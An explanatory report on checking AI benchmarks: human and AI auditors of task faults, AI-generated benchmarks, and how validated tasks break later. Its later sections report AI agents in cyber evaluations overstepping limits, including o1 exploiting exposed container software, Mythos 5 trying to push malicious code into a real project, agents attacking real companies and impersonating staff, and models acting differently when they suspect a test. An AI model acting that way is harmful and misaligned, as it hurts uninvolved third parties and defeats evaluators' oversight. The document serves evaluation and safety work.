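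The result also depends on how willing the adjudicator is to overrule reviewers. For *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of software work that involves looking at the screen, two reviewers labelled records of 32 attempts. An adjudicator then examined the 110 labels on which they differed and changed 17 of the first reviewer's. The first reviewer may have been right about the other 93, or the adjudicator may have favoured that reviewer's labels. Hiding which label came first from the adjudicator would prevent this bias.

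For the same reason, reviewers should record their own verdicts before seeing anyone else's. Suppose the second reviewer reads the first reviewer's list of 30 faults and simply endorses it. The two lists then match perfectly, so the overlap formula estimates a total of 30 faults, with none missed. The second review has added no independent evidence, but the agreement figures make the results look unusually reliable. The same problem arises if the first list comes from an AI auditor.

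The *IdeaAMBIG* reviewers could not see each other's decisions, and the benchmark reports how often they agreed before anyone settled their disputes. The timing matters because reviewers who have discussed a task will agree more often. Complete independence is hard to achieve in a small team. *CUA-SWE*, for example, discloses that its second reviewer had already seen summaries of earlier results and some sample cases, though not the first reviewer's new labels.

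## Can AI auditors do the checking instead?

Human review of a SWE-bench task costs about $100, whereas Auto Benchmark Audit, an AI auditor from Wang and colleagues, costs about 60 cents per task, or $200 to $400 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. A developer who can't afford more reviewers might therefore want AI to do all the checking. Wang and colleagues tried the auditor on the proposed repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 and have since run it on more than 34,000 tasks.

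### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

The user supplies a benchmark's name and web address. One AI agent downloads the code and data, works out what counts as a single task, and writes a program that lists every task in a common format. Each entry contains the instructions, the expected answer, and the locations of the grader and the reference solution. This step lets the same auditor handle benchmarks as different as Terminal-Bench 2, where a task is a folder of files, and Humanity's Last Exam, where a task is a short text question with an answer.

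A second agent then audits each task in a new session, so its opinion of one task can't affect the next. For the survey, this agent was Claude Opus 4.7. In static mode, it reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of earlier attempts, including the commands an AI agent ran, the work it submitted and the test results.

For each fault, the auditor records the type, the severity, the files that show it, the likely effect and a suggested repair. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, an agent must install Windows 3.11 in an emulator (a program that imitates another computer) and let outside software control the keyboard. The instructions don't specify a method, but the grader checks for a connection only at `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. The auditor suggested either naming that location in the instructions or having the grader accept any working connection.

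The auditor judges severity by whether most of five hypothetical experienced developers, given only the instructions, would produce work that the tests accept. In the hotel challenge, leaving out the name of the flag file would be a major fault if nothing on the machine revealed it, but a minor one if a careful solver could find it in a settings file. A very difficult injection would not be a fault, because solvers would still know what they had to do. A grader that accepts plainly wrong work also counts as a major fault, although five honest developers would probably never notice it.

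### A survey of 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues took their benchmarks from the announcements of five recent AI models and from papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Their auditor examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in static mode, sampling the larger benchmarks. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

The rate of major faults was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment. Mathematics questions usually have a single answer that software can check. Safety benchmarks more often rely on AI judges and scoring rubrics, and about half the faults the auditor reported in them involved grading.

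Three benchmarks account for much of the safety figure. The auditor reported major faults in 197 of 200 tasks from BenchmarkCards, 115 of 116 from PrefCleanBench and 176 of 200 from SeCodePLT. Without these three, the rate for safety and alignment would be about a third. When an auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the developer probably has one problem to investigate, either a fault that all the tasks share or a mismatch between the benchmark and the auditor's questions.

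For some well-known benchmarks, the auditor's results can be set beside those of people:

| Benchmark | Auditor: major fault | Auditor: major or minor fault | Human audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 4% | 11% | At least 16% (OpenAI) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12% | 31% | 34% (OpenAI's engineers) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 6% | 27% | 31% (repaired by the maintainers) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27% | 41% | 18% to about 30% of some science questions |

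On the three coding benchmarks, the auditor found major faults much less often than people found faults. Including minor faults brings the auditor's totals for SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2 close to the human figures, though the auditor and the people may have flagged different tasks.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of an auditor's reported faults that are real, and recall is the share of real faults that it reports. False alarms lower precision, and missed faults lower recall. Neither measure is enough alone, because an auditor could get perfect recall by flagging every task, or perfect precision by reporting a single obvious fault.

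Wang and colleagues measured precision by having people check a sample of the findings. The reviewers fully agreed with 73% of 56 major findings from static mode, or 91% counting partial agreement. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63% and 83%. On SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had records of earlier attempts, reviewers fully agreed with 92% of 25 major findings.

The records probably helped, because an auditor that can see a reasonable solution fail has less to infer. But the 73% comes from 12 benchmarks and the 92% from only one, so the choice of benchmark may explain part of the difference. The reviewers also read the auditor's argument before deciding, which may have made them more likely to agree.

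Recall is harder to measure because it requires a list of all the real faults. For Terminal-Bench 2, the researchers used the 21 faults they had counted in the maintainers' proposed repairs. In trajectory mode, the auditor found 14 of them (67%) under strict matching, which required it to identify the same cause. It noticed something related in another three, bringing the total to 81%.

The auditor missed the other four completely. One was a leak in a task called fix-git, where files left on the machine let agents cheat. Another was the database task whose grader required the file to stay identical byte for byte. A third was a grader that rejected a valid way of building a program. So the auditor can miss faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them.

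The researchers also point out that the auditor flagged the pylint and SymPy tasks that OpenAI had used as examples of unfair tests. The auditor didn't search the web, but its underlying model may have seen discussions of these tasks during training, so these two successes are weak evidence.

### What the errors mean for the 25.7%

False alarms make the survey's headline rate too high, because some of the tasks it counts are sound. Misses make it too low, because some faulty tasks are not in the count. If precision and recall were known, the true rate would be:

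true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

With a precision of 73%, about 19% of the tasks would be both flagged and faulty. With a recall of 67%, those would be two-thirds of all the faulty tasks, so the true rate would be about 28%, close to the share of tasks flagged.

This is partly luck, and the estimate is rough. With only 21 known faults, the auditor's recall could plausibly be from 45% to 83%, which would put the true rate between 23% and 42%. The recall figure also comes from trajectory mode, whereas the survey used static mode. On eight benchmarks examined in both modes, static mode gave a major rating to only about half of what trajectory mode had rated major. If recall in the survey was only 50%, the true rate would be about 38%.

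Precision could also be higher for whole tasks than for individual findings, which are what the reviewers judged. Each flagged task had 1.6 major findings on average, and a task with two findings is still faulty if only one is a false alarm.

These corrections are even less reliable for the 42.2%, because the main precision check covered 12 benchmarks and none were safety or medical ones. The auditor may be much less accurate on those benchmarks, especially where judging the grader requires medical knowledge or a view about what counts as harmful. The high rate is a good reason for experts to examine them, but it doesn't yet measure how many of their tasks are faulty.

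### BenchGuard and COBA

BenchGuard, the auditor developed by Tu and colleagues, is simpler. It puts a task's instructions, reference solution, grader and software settings into a single request to an AI model. The model has to work out what the task requires, then check the solution, the grader, the instructions and the software in turn. Finally, it merges findings that a single repair would resolve.

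Tu and colleagues tested BenchGuard on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had already revised 17 of these tasks, correcting 24 issues. The best of five AI models found 13 of the issues (54%), and the five together found 20 (83%). The whole audit cost less than $15.

Using five models helped, but it also created a lot of extra reading. Together the models produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, and 272 of these matched none of the experts' corrections. The researchers sorted through the 272 in under an hour and considered 24 of them strong candidates for real inconsistencies, covering five distinct problems. Many of the others were minor warnings or questions of scientific convention. A team with 5,000 tasks would have a hundred times as much to sort.

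On the same BIXBench tasks, with both auditors using Claude Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 issues and BenchGuard found 13. Half of Auto Benchmark Audit's findings matched an expert correction, compared with 39% of BenchGuard's. Each found ten of the 12 known faults in ScienceAgentBench. Letting the auditor explore the files seems to help a little, but adding different models helped more on BIXBench.

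The ScienceAgentBench result is also weaker evidence about recall than the BIXBench result. Tu and colleagues found the 12 faults through their own auditing, and the benchmark's authors then confirmed them, so the list could not include faults that neither the authors nor an AI auditor had noticed.

Suh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSuite*, combine AI review with fixed rules in a system called COBA. They observe that many faults are mismatches between the user's request, the tools, the expected answer and the scoring rules. Fixed rules work well for some of these mismatches. For instance, a short program could check that every tool in the expected solution is available to the agent, and it would give the same result every time. Other faults, such as an unclear request, have to be found by reading the request. The researchers report that COBA closely matches expert reviewers and finds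 problems that are difficult to catch by hand.

### Faults that experts overlook

The developers of these auditors think adding more human reviewers would not be enough, because experts overlook their own assumptions and non-experts can't fill the gaps.

For example, one BIXBench question asked for all the genes whose activity differed significantly between groups of samples. The reference program removed two samples, KL3 and WL3, before the analysis, but the instructions didn't mention this. All five models behind BenchGuard reported the discrepancy, but the experts who re-reviewed the question had not fixed it. Tu and colleagues suggest that the program's author knew of a good scientific reason to remove the samples. A solver who didn't know that reason would analyse different data and could get a different answer.

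In a ScienceAgentBench task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs written in SMILES, a notation that represents a molecule as a string of characters. The grader searched the list for the ordinary name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Annotators and nine subject experts reviewed the benchmark over several rounds and missed the mismatch. Finding it takes little chemistry, only a careful comparison of the instructions with the grader, which software can repeat for every task without fatigue.

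An AI auditor can also find factual errors if it has the right knowledge. One item in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, showed a fresco of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asked what kind of building it was made for. The answer key gave "royal palace". The auditor recognised the fresco as one made for a convent in Florence, and a human reviewer agreed.

Experts can also make unnecessary changes. In another BIXBench question, they added an instruction to report a difference as a decimal rather than a percentage, although the grader already accepted both. The change probably did little harm, but it shows that an expert's correction isn't always proof of a fault, so some of the issues BenchGuard "missed" may not have needed fixing.

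### Benchmarks that AI builds and checks

Some developers have automated both the writing and the checking of tasks. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes four AI agents that produce tasks for web-browsing agents. One plans the task, another builds the website, and a third repairs faults and adds realistic nuisances such as pop-up advertisements. The last opens the website in a real browser and replays the reference solution, which must reach the expected answer within 50 actions.

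Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Replaying the solution catches problems that may not be visible in the code, such as buttons that don't appear and pages that crash. The researchers say the replay certifies that every remaining task is solvable. This is true in a narrow sense, but like any run of a reference solution, the replay doesn't show that the instructions are sufficient.

The models' scores provide some of that missing evidence. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed 76% of the tasks without seeing the solution, so most of the instructions must be adequate unless the model often used shortcuts. It passed 58% of the hardest third. The other 42% may be difficult or unclear, and there are no human results to distinguish the two.

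In *STAGE-Claw*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) also had AI write and check tasks, for personal assistants that manage calendars, email and notes. The checking agent builds each task's environment twice and compares the results to confirm that every model will start from the same position. It also checks that the task is complete, difficult enough and can be graded objectively by software. The agent combines its verdicts into a score out of 100, and a task needs more than 80 to pass. As with the Agentic Benchmark Checklist's single score, good marks elsewhere can make up for a serious fault.

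Three people then reviewed the 46 candidate tasks for unclear instructions, wrong answers, shortcuts and leaks, and excluded six (13%). At the same rate, reviewers would exclude about 120 of WebForge's 934 tasks. The real number could be much higher or lower because the two systems use different checks, and Yuan and colleagues had no human reviewers to measure it.

### Why people are still needed

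Several AI models can miss the same issues, just as several people can. BenchGuard's five models together found 20 of the 24 BIXBench issues. Their individual results imply that they would have found about 23 if they had missed issues independently. None of them flagged one question's ambiguous use of the term "frequency ratio", perhaps because they all interpreted it the same way.

Blind spots do more damage when the auditor resembles the models that take the test. Suppose an answer key is correct, but most AI models have learned a common misconception. They fail the question, and an auditor with the same misconception reports that the key is wrong. If the developer trusts the auditor and changes the key to match the misconception, those models' scores rise. Using an auditor from another company would reduce this risk but not remove it, because companies train their models on much of the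 same text.

Adding a pilot player, a person who attempts the task without seeing the tests or the solution, would help in a different way. The attempt would show what someone actually does with the instructions. Auto Benchmark Audit has to predict what five developers would do with them, and it does so after reading the tests and the solution.

Someone also has to decide what a task is meant to require. In the BIXBench question with the two removed samples, the developer could tell solvers to remove them, which would test whether an agent can carry out a specified analysis. Alternatively, the developer could explain how to recognise unsuitable samples and let the agent find them, which would also test scientific judgement. Either repair would make the instructions and the solution agree, so an auditor that checks only for agreement would have no basis for choosing between them.

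The same decision can determine whether there is a fault at all. In one Terminal-Bench 2 task, the goal is to find the moments when an athlete takes off and lands in a video. The auditor reported the definition of those moments as a major fault, but the human reviewer rejected the finding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable auditors will disagree about borderline cases, and that their auditor has the same weaknesses as the model it runs on.

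### Do higher scores mean fairer tests?

Wang and colleagues recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that their auditor had flagged in trajectory mode. Average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6 on Terminal-Bench 2. If all the flagged tasks were unfair, the original scores substantially understated what the agents could do.

But removing hard tasks also raises scores. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%. An auditor flags 100 tasks, of which the agent passed 40 and failed 60. Removing the flagged tasks leaves 360 passes out of 400, or 90%. The score rises by the same amount whether the 60 failures came from broken graders or from tasks that were too hard for the agent.

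Much of the increase came from tasks with only minor faults, which by the auditor's definition a competent solver can overcome. Removing every flagged task raised scores among the top 15 systems on SWE-bench Verified by about 12 points, while removing only the tasks with major faults raised them by about five. The five-point increase is better evidence of unfairness because people confirmed nearly all of the major faults they checked on that benchmark.

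The changes in ranking are similarly ambiguous. Two systems on the Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, ForgeCode and Terminus-KIRA, both used Claude Opus 4.6. ForgeCode originally led by 81.8% to 74.7%, but without the flagged tasks it scored 88.2% and Terminus-KIRA scored 88.4%, so its lead had come from the flagged tasks. ForgeCode may have been better at guessing what unclear instructions required, or better at hard tasks.

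The researchers did test a related objection, that an auditor that reads the records of earlier attempts might simply be flagging the tasks the agent failed. They sorted the tasks by whether the agent had passed and whether the auditor had reported a major fault, then compared trajectory mode with static mode. If the auditor were only flagging failures in trajectory mode, its additional flags should have fallen almost entirely on failed tasks. On most benchmarks, it flagged about as many passed tasks in trajectory mode as in static mode, or more.

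This is good evidence that the auditor doesn't just treat the agent's failures as faults in the tasks. It doesn't show whether the flagged tasks were unfair or only hard, because an auditor that confused difficulty with unfairness would also flag hard tasks that the agent passed. The auditor is instructed to ignore difficulty, but the test doesn't show how well it does so.

Repairing the flagged tasks and running the same agents again would be a better test. Buchanan and colleagues compared the original and repaired versions of Terminal-Bench 2 and found that pass rates on five tasks rose sharply after the repair. Such a large rise is hard to explain by difficulty if the repair only stated a missing requirement or stopped the grader from rejecting valid work. If agents still fail a task after a sound repair, the task was probably hard as well as flawed, and removing it would have made the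 agents look better than they are.

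## What can go wrong after a task has been validated?

A sound task can become unsound even if nobody changes its grader. A pilot player's success shows that one version of the task was solvable under the settings used at the time, and if a red-teamer finds no shortcut, we learn only that an attacker of roughly that skill found none. Evaluators may reuse the task for years, often with different settings and on much stronger models.

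### What changes between the check and the run

Suppose a penetration tester solves the hotel challenge in March, and a red-teamer finds no way around it. A colleague later shortens the instructions and cuts the sentence that names the flag file. When the engineer gives the task to a new AI agent in September, the agent has to guess where to save the flag, even though the task was fair in March.

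The colleague may also have opened the internet connection so that agents can download tools. An agent could then search for a walkthrough or end up on computers that have nothing to do with the hotel. Closing a connection can also cause trouble if solvers need a tool that isn't on their machine.

The software a task depends on can change even when nobody edits the task. If the setup script installs the latest version of the database each time, an update may block the injection. Such changes had affected some of the tasks repaired in Terminal-Bench 2.

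A pilot player's success also doesn't show how much computation an agent needs. AISI found that raising the limit on computation changes agents' measured ability and how fast the best models appear to be improving. Scores from runs with different limits are therefore hard to compare, even if the task's files are identical.

Answers can leak at any time. If a player publishes a walkthrough in June, a model released in September may have learned it in training, just as models had learned some of the answers to SWE-bench Verified.

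Lastly, the agents improve. The red-teamer may have given up after a day, but a stronger agent may try hundreds of routes, some of which lead outside the challenge. The engineer can freeze everything else but not the agents, because the purpose of the test is to try it on new models.

### A target that failed to start

A challenge broke in this way in 2024, while OpenAI was testing an early version of its o1 model. The o1 system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that OpenAI published that September, describes a capture-the-flag challenge whose target was meant to run in a separate container, a sealed-off environment similar to a virtual machine. A bug in the test infrastructure stopped the container from starting, so the intended solution was impossible. A second mistake gave the model access to the software that manages the containers. The model found this software while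 looking for the missing target and used it to start a new copy that revealed the flag.

The flag was genuine, so comparing it with the answer key would not have exposed the problem. The model had shown that it could work around a broken system, but not that it could exploit the weakness the challenge was meant to test. A less resourceful model would have failed, and that failure would not have shown whether it could exploit the weakness either. The same fault can therefore raise a strong model's score and lower a weak one's.

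A pilot player who tried the challenge on a day when the target started would have noticed nothing wrong. A red-teamer might have found the exposed management software if OpenAI had let them attack the systems around the challenge as well as the challenge itself, but they could not have known that the target would later fail to start. Running the reference solution just before the model's attempt would have revealed that failure.

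### Prompts that ruled out the intended solution

In July 2026, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts by seven models. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag (OpenAI, 2026). AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the filters that developers use to prevent misuse.

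In ten of the attempts, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project, and a human maintainer refused to accept it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Nine of the ten attempts were by Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026):

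| Model | Attempts | Attempts with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This happened partly because AISI had misconfigured the prompt in some runs, and the agent wrongly concluded that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* explains that the error marked the intended entry point as out of bounds. In the hotel challenge, this would be like asking for the manager's notes but forbidding the solver to touch the login page.

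A pilot player would probably have spotted this quickly, but only if given one of the faulty prompts. Rerunning the reference solution would not have revealed the error, because the script doesn't use the prompt. AISI needed to check that the final prompt for each run put every system on the solution's route in scope.

Agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so correct prompts would not have prevented everything. AISI lists several other causes. The agents were persistent, and nobody had told them not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it was too slow to revisit that judgement. It had some warning from its own cheating study, published four days before these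 runs began, which described a model that went outside a challenge AISI had accidentally made impossible.

A red-teamer with the agents' instructions would have had a good chance of noticing that the rules didn't cover the internet. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network restrictions, and found the result "entirely unsurprising". His criticism seems fair, even though it is easy to make in hindsight, because AISI reports that it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

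AISI later tested how far better information would have helped. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the most serious attempt in a simulation without internet access. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section forbidding the attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

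Evaluators would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight. Even so, the experiment suggests that an evaluator can't rely on wording alone to keep an agent inside the test. It also points to a problem that can arise many hours into a task, when an agent depends on summaries that may contain its earlier mistakes. A pilot player can't check for this, because a person works from the original instructions and their own memory.

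The institute promised tighter controls on internet access, monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run, and changes to how it designs evaluations, including extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations, after pausing the riskiest ones.

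AISI is also giving METR the records of the incident for an independent review. This matters because the published analyses come from the institute that ran the test and the company that made the model.

### A fictional company with a real website

The third case combined two mistakes. Irregular, a security company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, invented a target for a capture-the-flag challenge and gave it a name that happened to match a real internet address. The test was also connected to the internet, although it was supposed to be closed off and the models had been told that it was. An OpenAI model broke into the real website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

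Anthropic's models had the same problem in Irregular's environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which a model struggled to reach its simulated target, then found a real company with the same name online and attacked it.

The shared name was dangerous only because the network was open to the internet. Internet access also caused harm without a shared name in another of Irregular's challenges, where a model that couldn't reach its fictional target searched online for alternatives and broke into an unrelated company's system. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to internet access controls, but argues that realistic tests need some controlled access because real attackers use the internet.

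A pilot player who had been told there was no internet would probably have reported finding a live website, but a player who reached the simulated target straight away would have had no reason to look for one. A red-teamer would have been more likely to find the open connection, because working out what a machine can reach is one of the first steps in an attack.

A short script could have caught both mistakes without either person. Before each run, it would try to contact an outside address from the agent's machine and cancel the run if the connection succeeded. It would also look up every invented name on the public internet. Designers can avoid the second problem by using addresses ending in .test or .example, which internet standards reserve so that no real site can have them. However, an agent might then realise that the target is fictional.

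Anthropic agrees that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company knew the internet connection was open. When one organisation builds a test and another supplies the model and the prompt, each may assume the other has checked the connection. The earliest known incident dates from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover the problem until July.

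### Checks before each run

An evaluator can run the reference solution before every attempt, from the agent's machine and with the agent's network settings. This takes little effort once the solution is a script, but the evaluator must restore the environment afterwards. If the check leaves the flag in /work/flag.txt, an agent that does nothing will pass. Running an idle agent after the check would reveal this mistake.

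A target can also fail during an attempt. If each of three connected environments had a 2% chance of going down during a long run, about 6% of attempts would become impossible to complete, even though the environments had passed the first check. Running the solution again after a failed attempt would help identify these cases, although if the solution fails too, the agent may have brought the target down itself.

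Keeping every piece of software at a fixed version stops updates from breaking a task. Storing a complete copy of the environment is safer than listing the versions, because a supplier may stop offering an old one. But in security tests, fixed versions leave newly discovered weaknesses unpatched, and these accumulate as shortcuts. If a test's hotel website stays on its March version, for example, a model released in September may have learned to exploit a weakness that researchers discovered in that version in June.

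The evaluator's settings need the same care. If the engineer records the exact prompt, network access and computing limits with each score, a later reader can tell whether two results are comparable and which runs used a faulty prompt.

Repairs to Terminal-Bench 2 moved some agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points, which is the best published evidence of how much maintenance can matter. The maintainers fixed older faults along with problems caused by outside changes, so it is unclear how much of the movement came from the outside changes.

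### Reading the records afterwards

Some faults can be found only by reading what the agent did. AISI learned of its incident three days after the runs began, when its security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving the test machines. Monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the agents' actions sooner.

Records also help an evaluator decide which attempts to count. Suppose an agent attempts 50 challenges, five of which fail to start, and solves 36 of the other 45. Its score is 72% if the evaluator counts the five as failures and 80% if the evaluator excludes them. If the agent gets two of the five flags some other way, its score over all 50 becomes 76%, which is closer to 80% only because two errors partly cancel. The evaluator should discard all five attempts and run them again.

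The evaluator has to look at the right records. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this review missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

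Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

The search found all four known incidents, which tested it much as planted faults would. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four 6% of the time, so this one was probably fairly sensitive. But four incidents is a small sample, and the reviewer was an AI model from the same family as the models under investigation. METR's separate investigation is therefore useful. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents, initially for eight weeks.

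AISI has also searched its older evaluations for similar behaviour, scanning about 40,000 records by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Testing again when stronger models arrive

The five other models in AISI's July test took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 attempts. If the institute had tried out the new range with only those models, it could easily have concluded that open internet access was safe. At the rates in the table, ten trial attempts would have revealed the problem about 25% of the time with GPT-5.6 Sol and about 90% of the time with Mythos 5. A trial with last year's models may therefore reveal little about how this year's models will behave.

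Developers should repeat the search for shortcuts whenever a much stronger model becomes available, and use that model as one of the attackers. On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues found that a stronger model still defeated some graders that a weaker one had helped repair. Developers should run the search in an isolated copy of the environment, because an attacker told to use any route may act outside it.

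Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three more such incidents in October 2026. Agents from an outside evaluation probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff, but didn't reach any private data.

A drawback of a closed copy is that models increasingly recognise when they are in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of attempts, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Opus 5 in 1%, while Opus 5.5 never did.

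These results may show rapid improvement in Anthropic's models, or only that the newer ones are better at noticing tests. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell which, because the newer models suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of their conduct. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. In 89% of its attempts, its reasoning described the results from its tools as fabricated, so it might act differently on a real network. Evaluators therefore still need network controls and live monitoring for the real run, even if they see no unsanctioned actions in a simulation.
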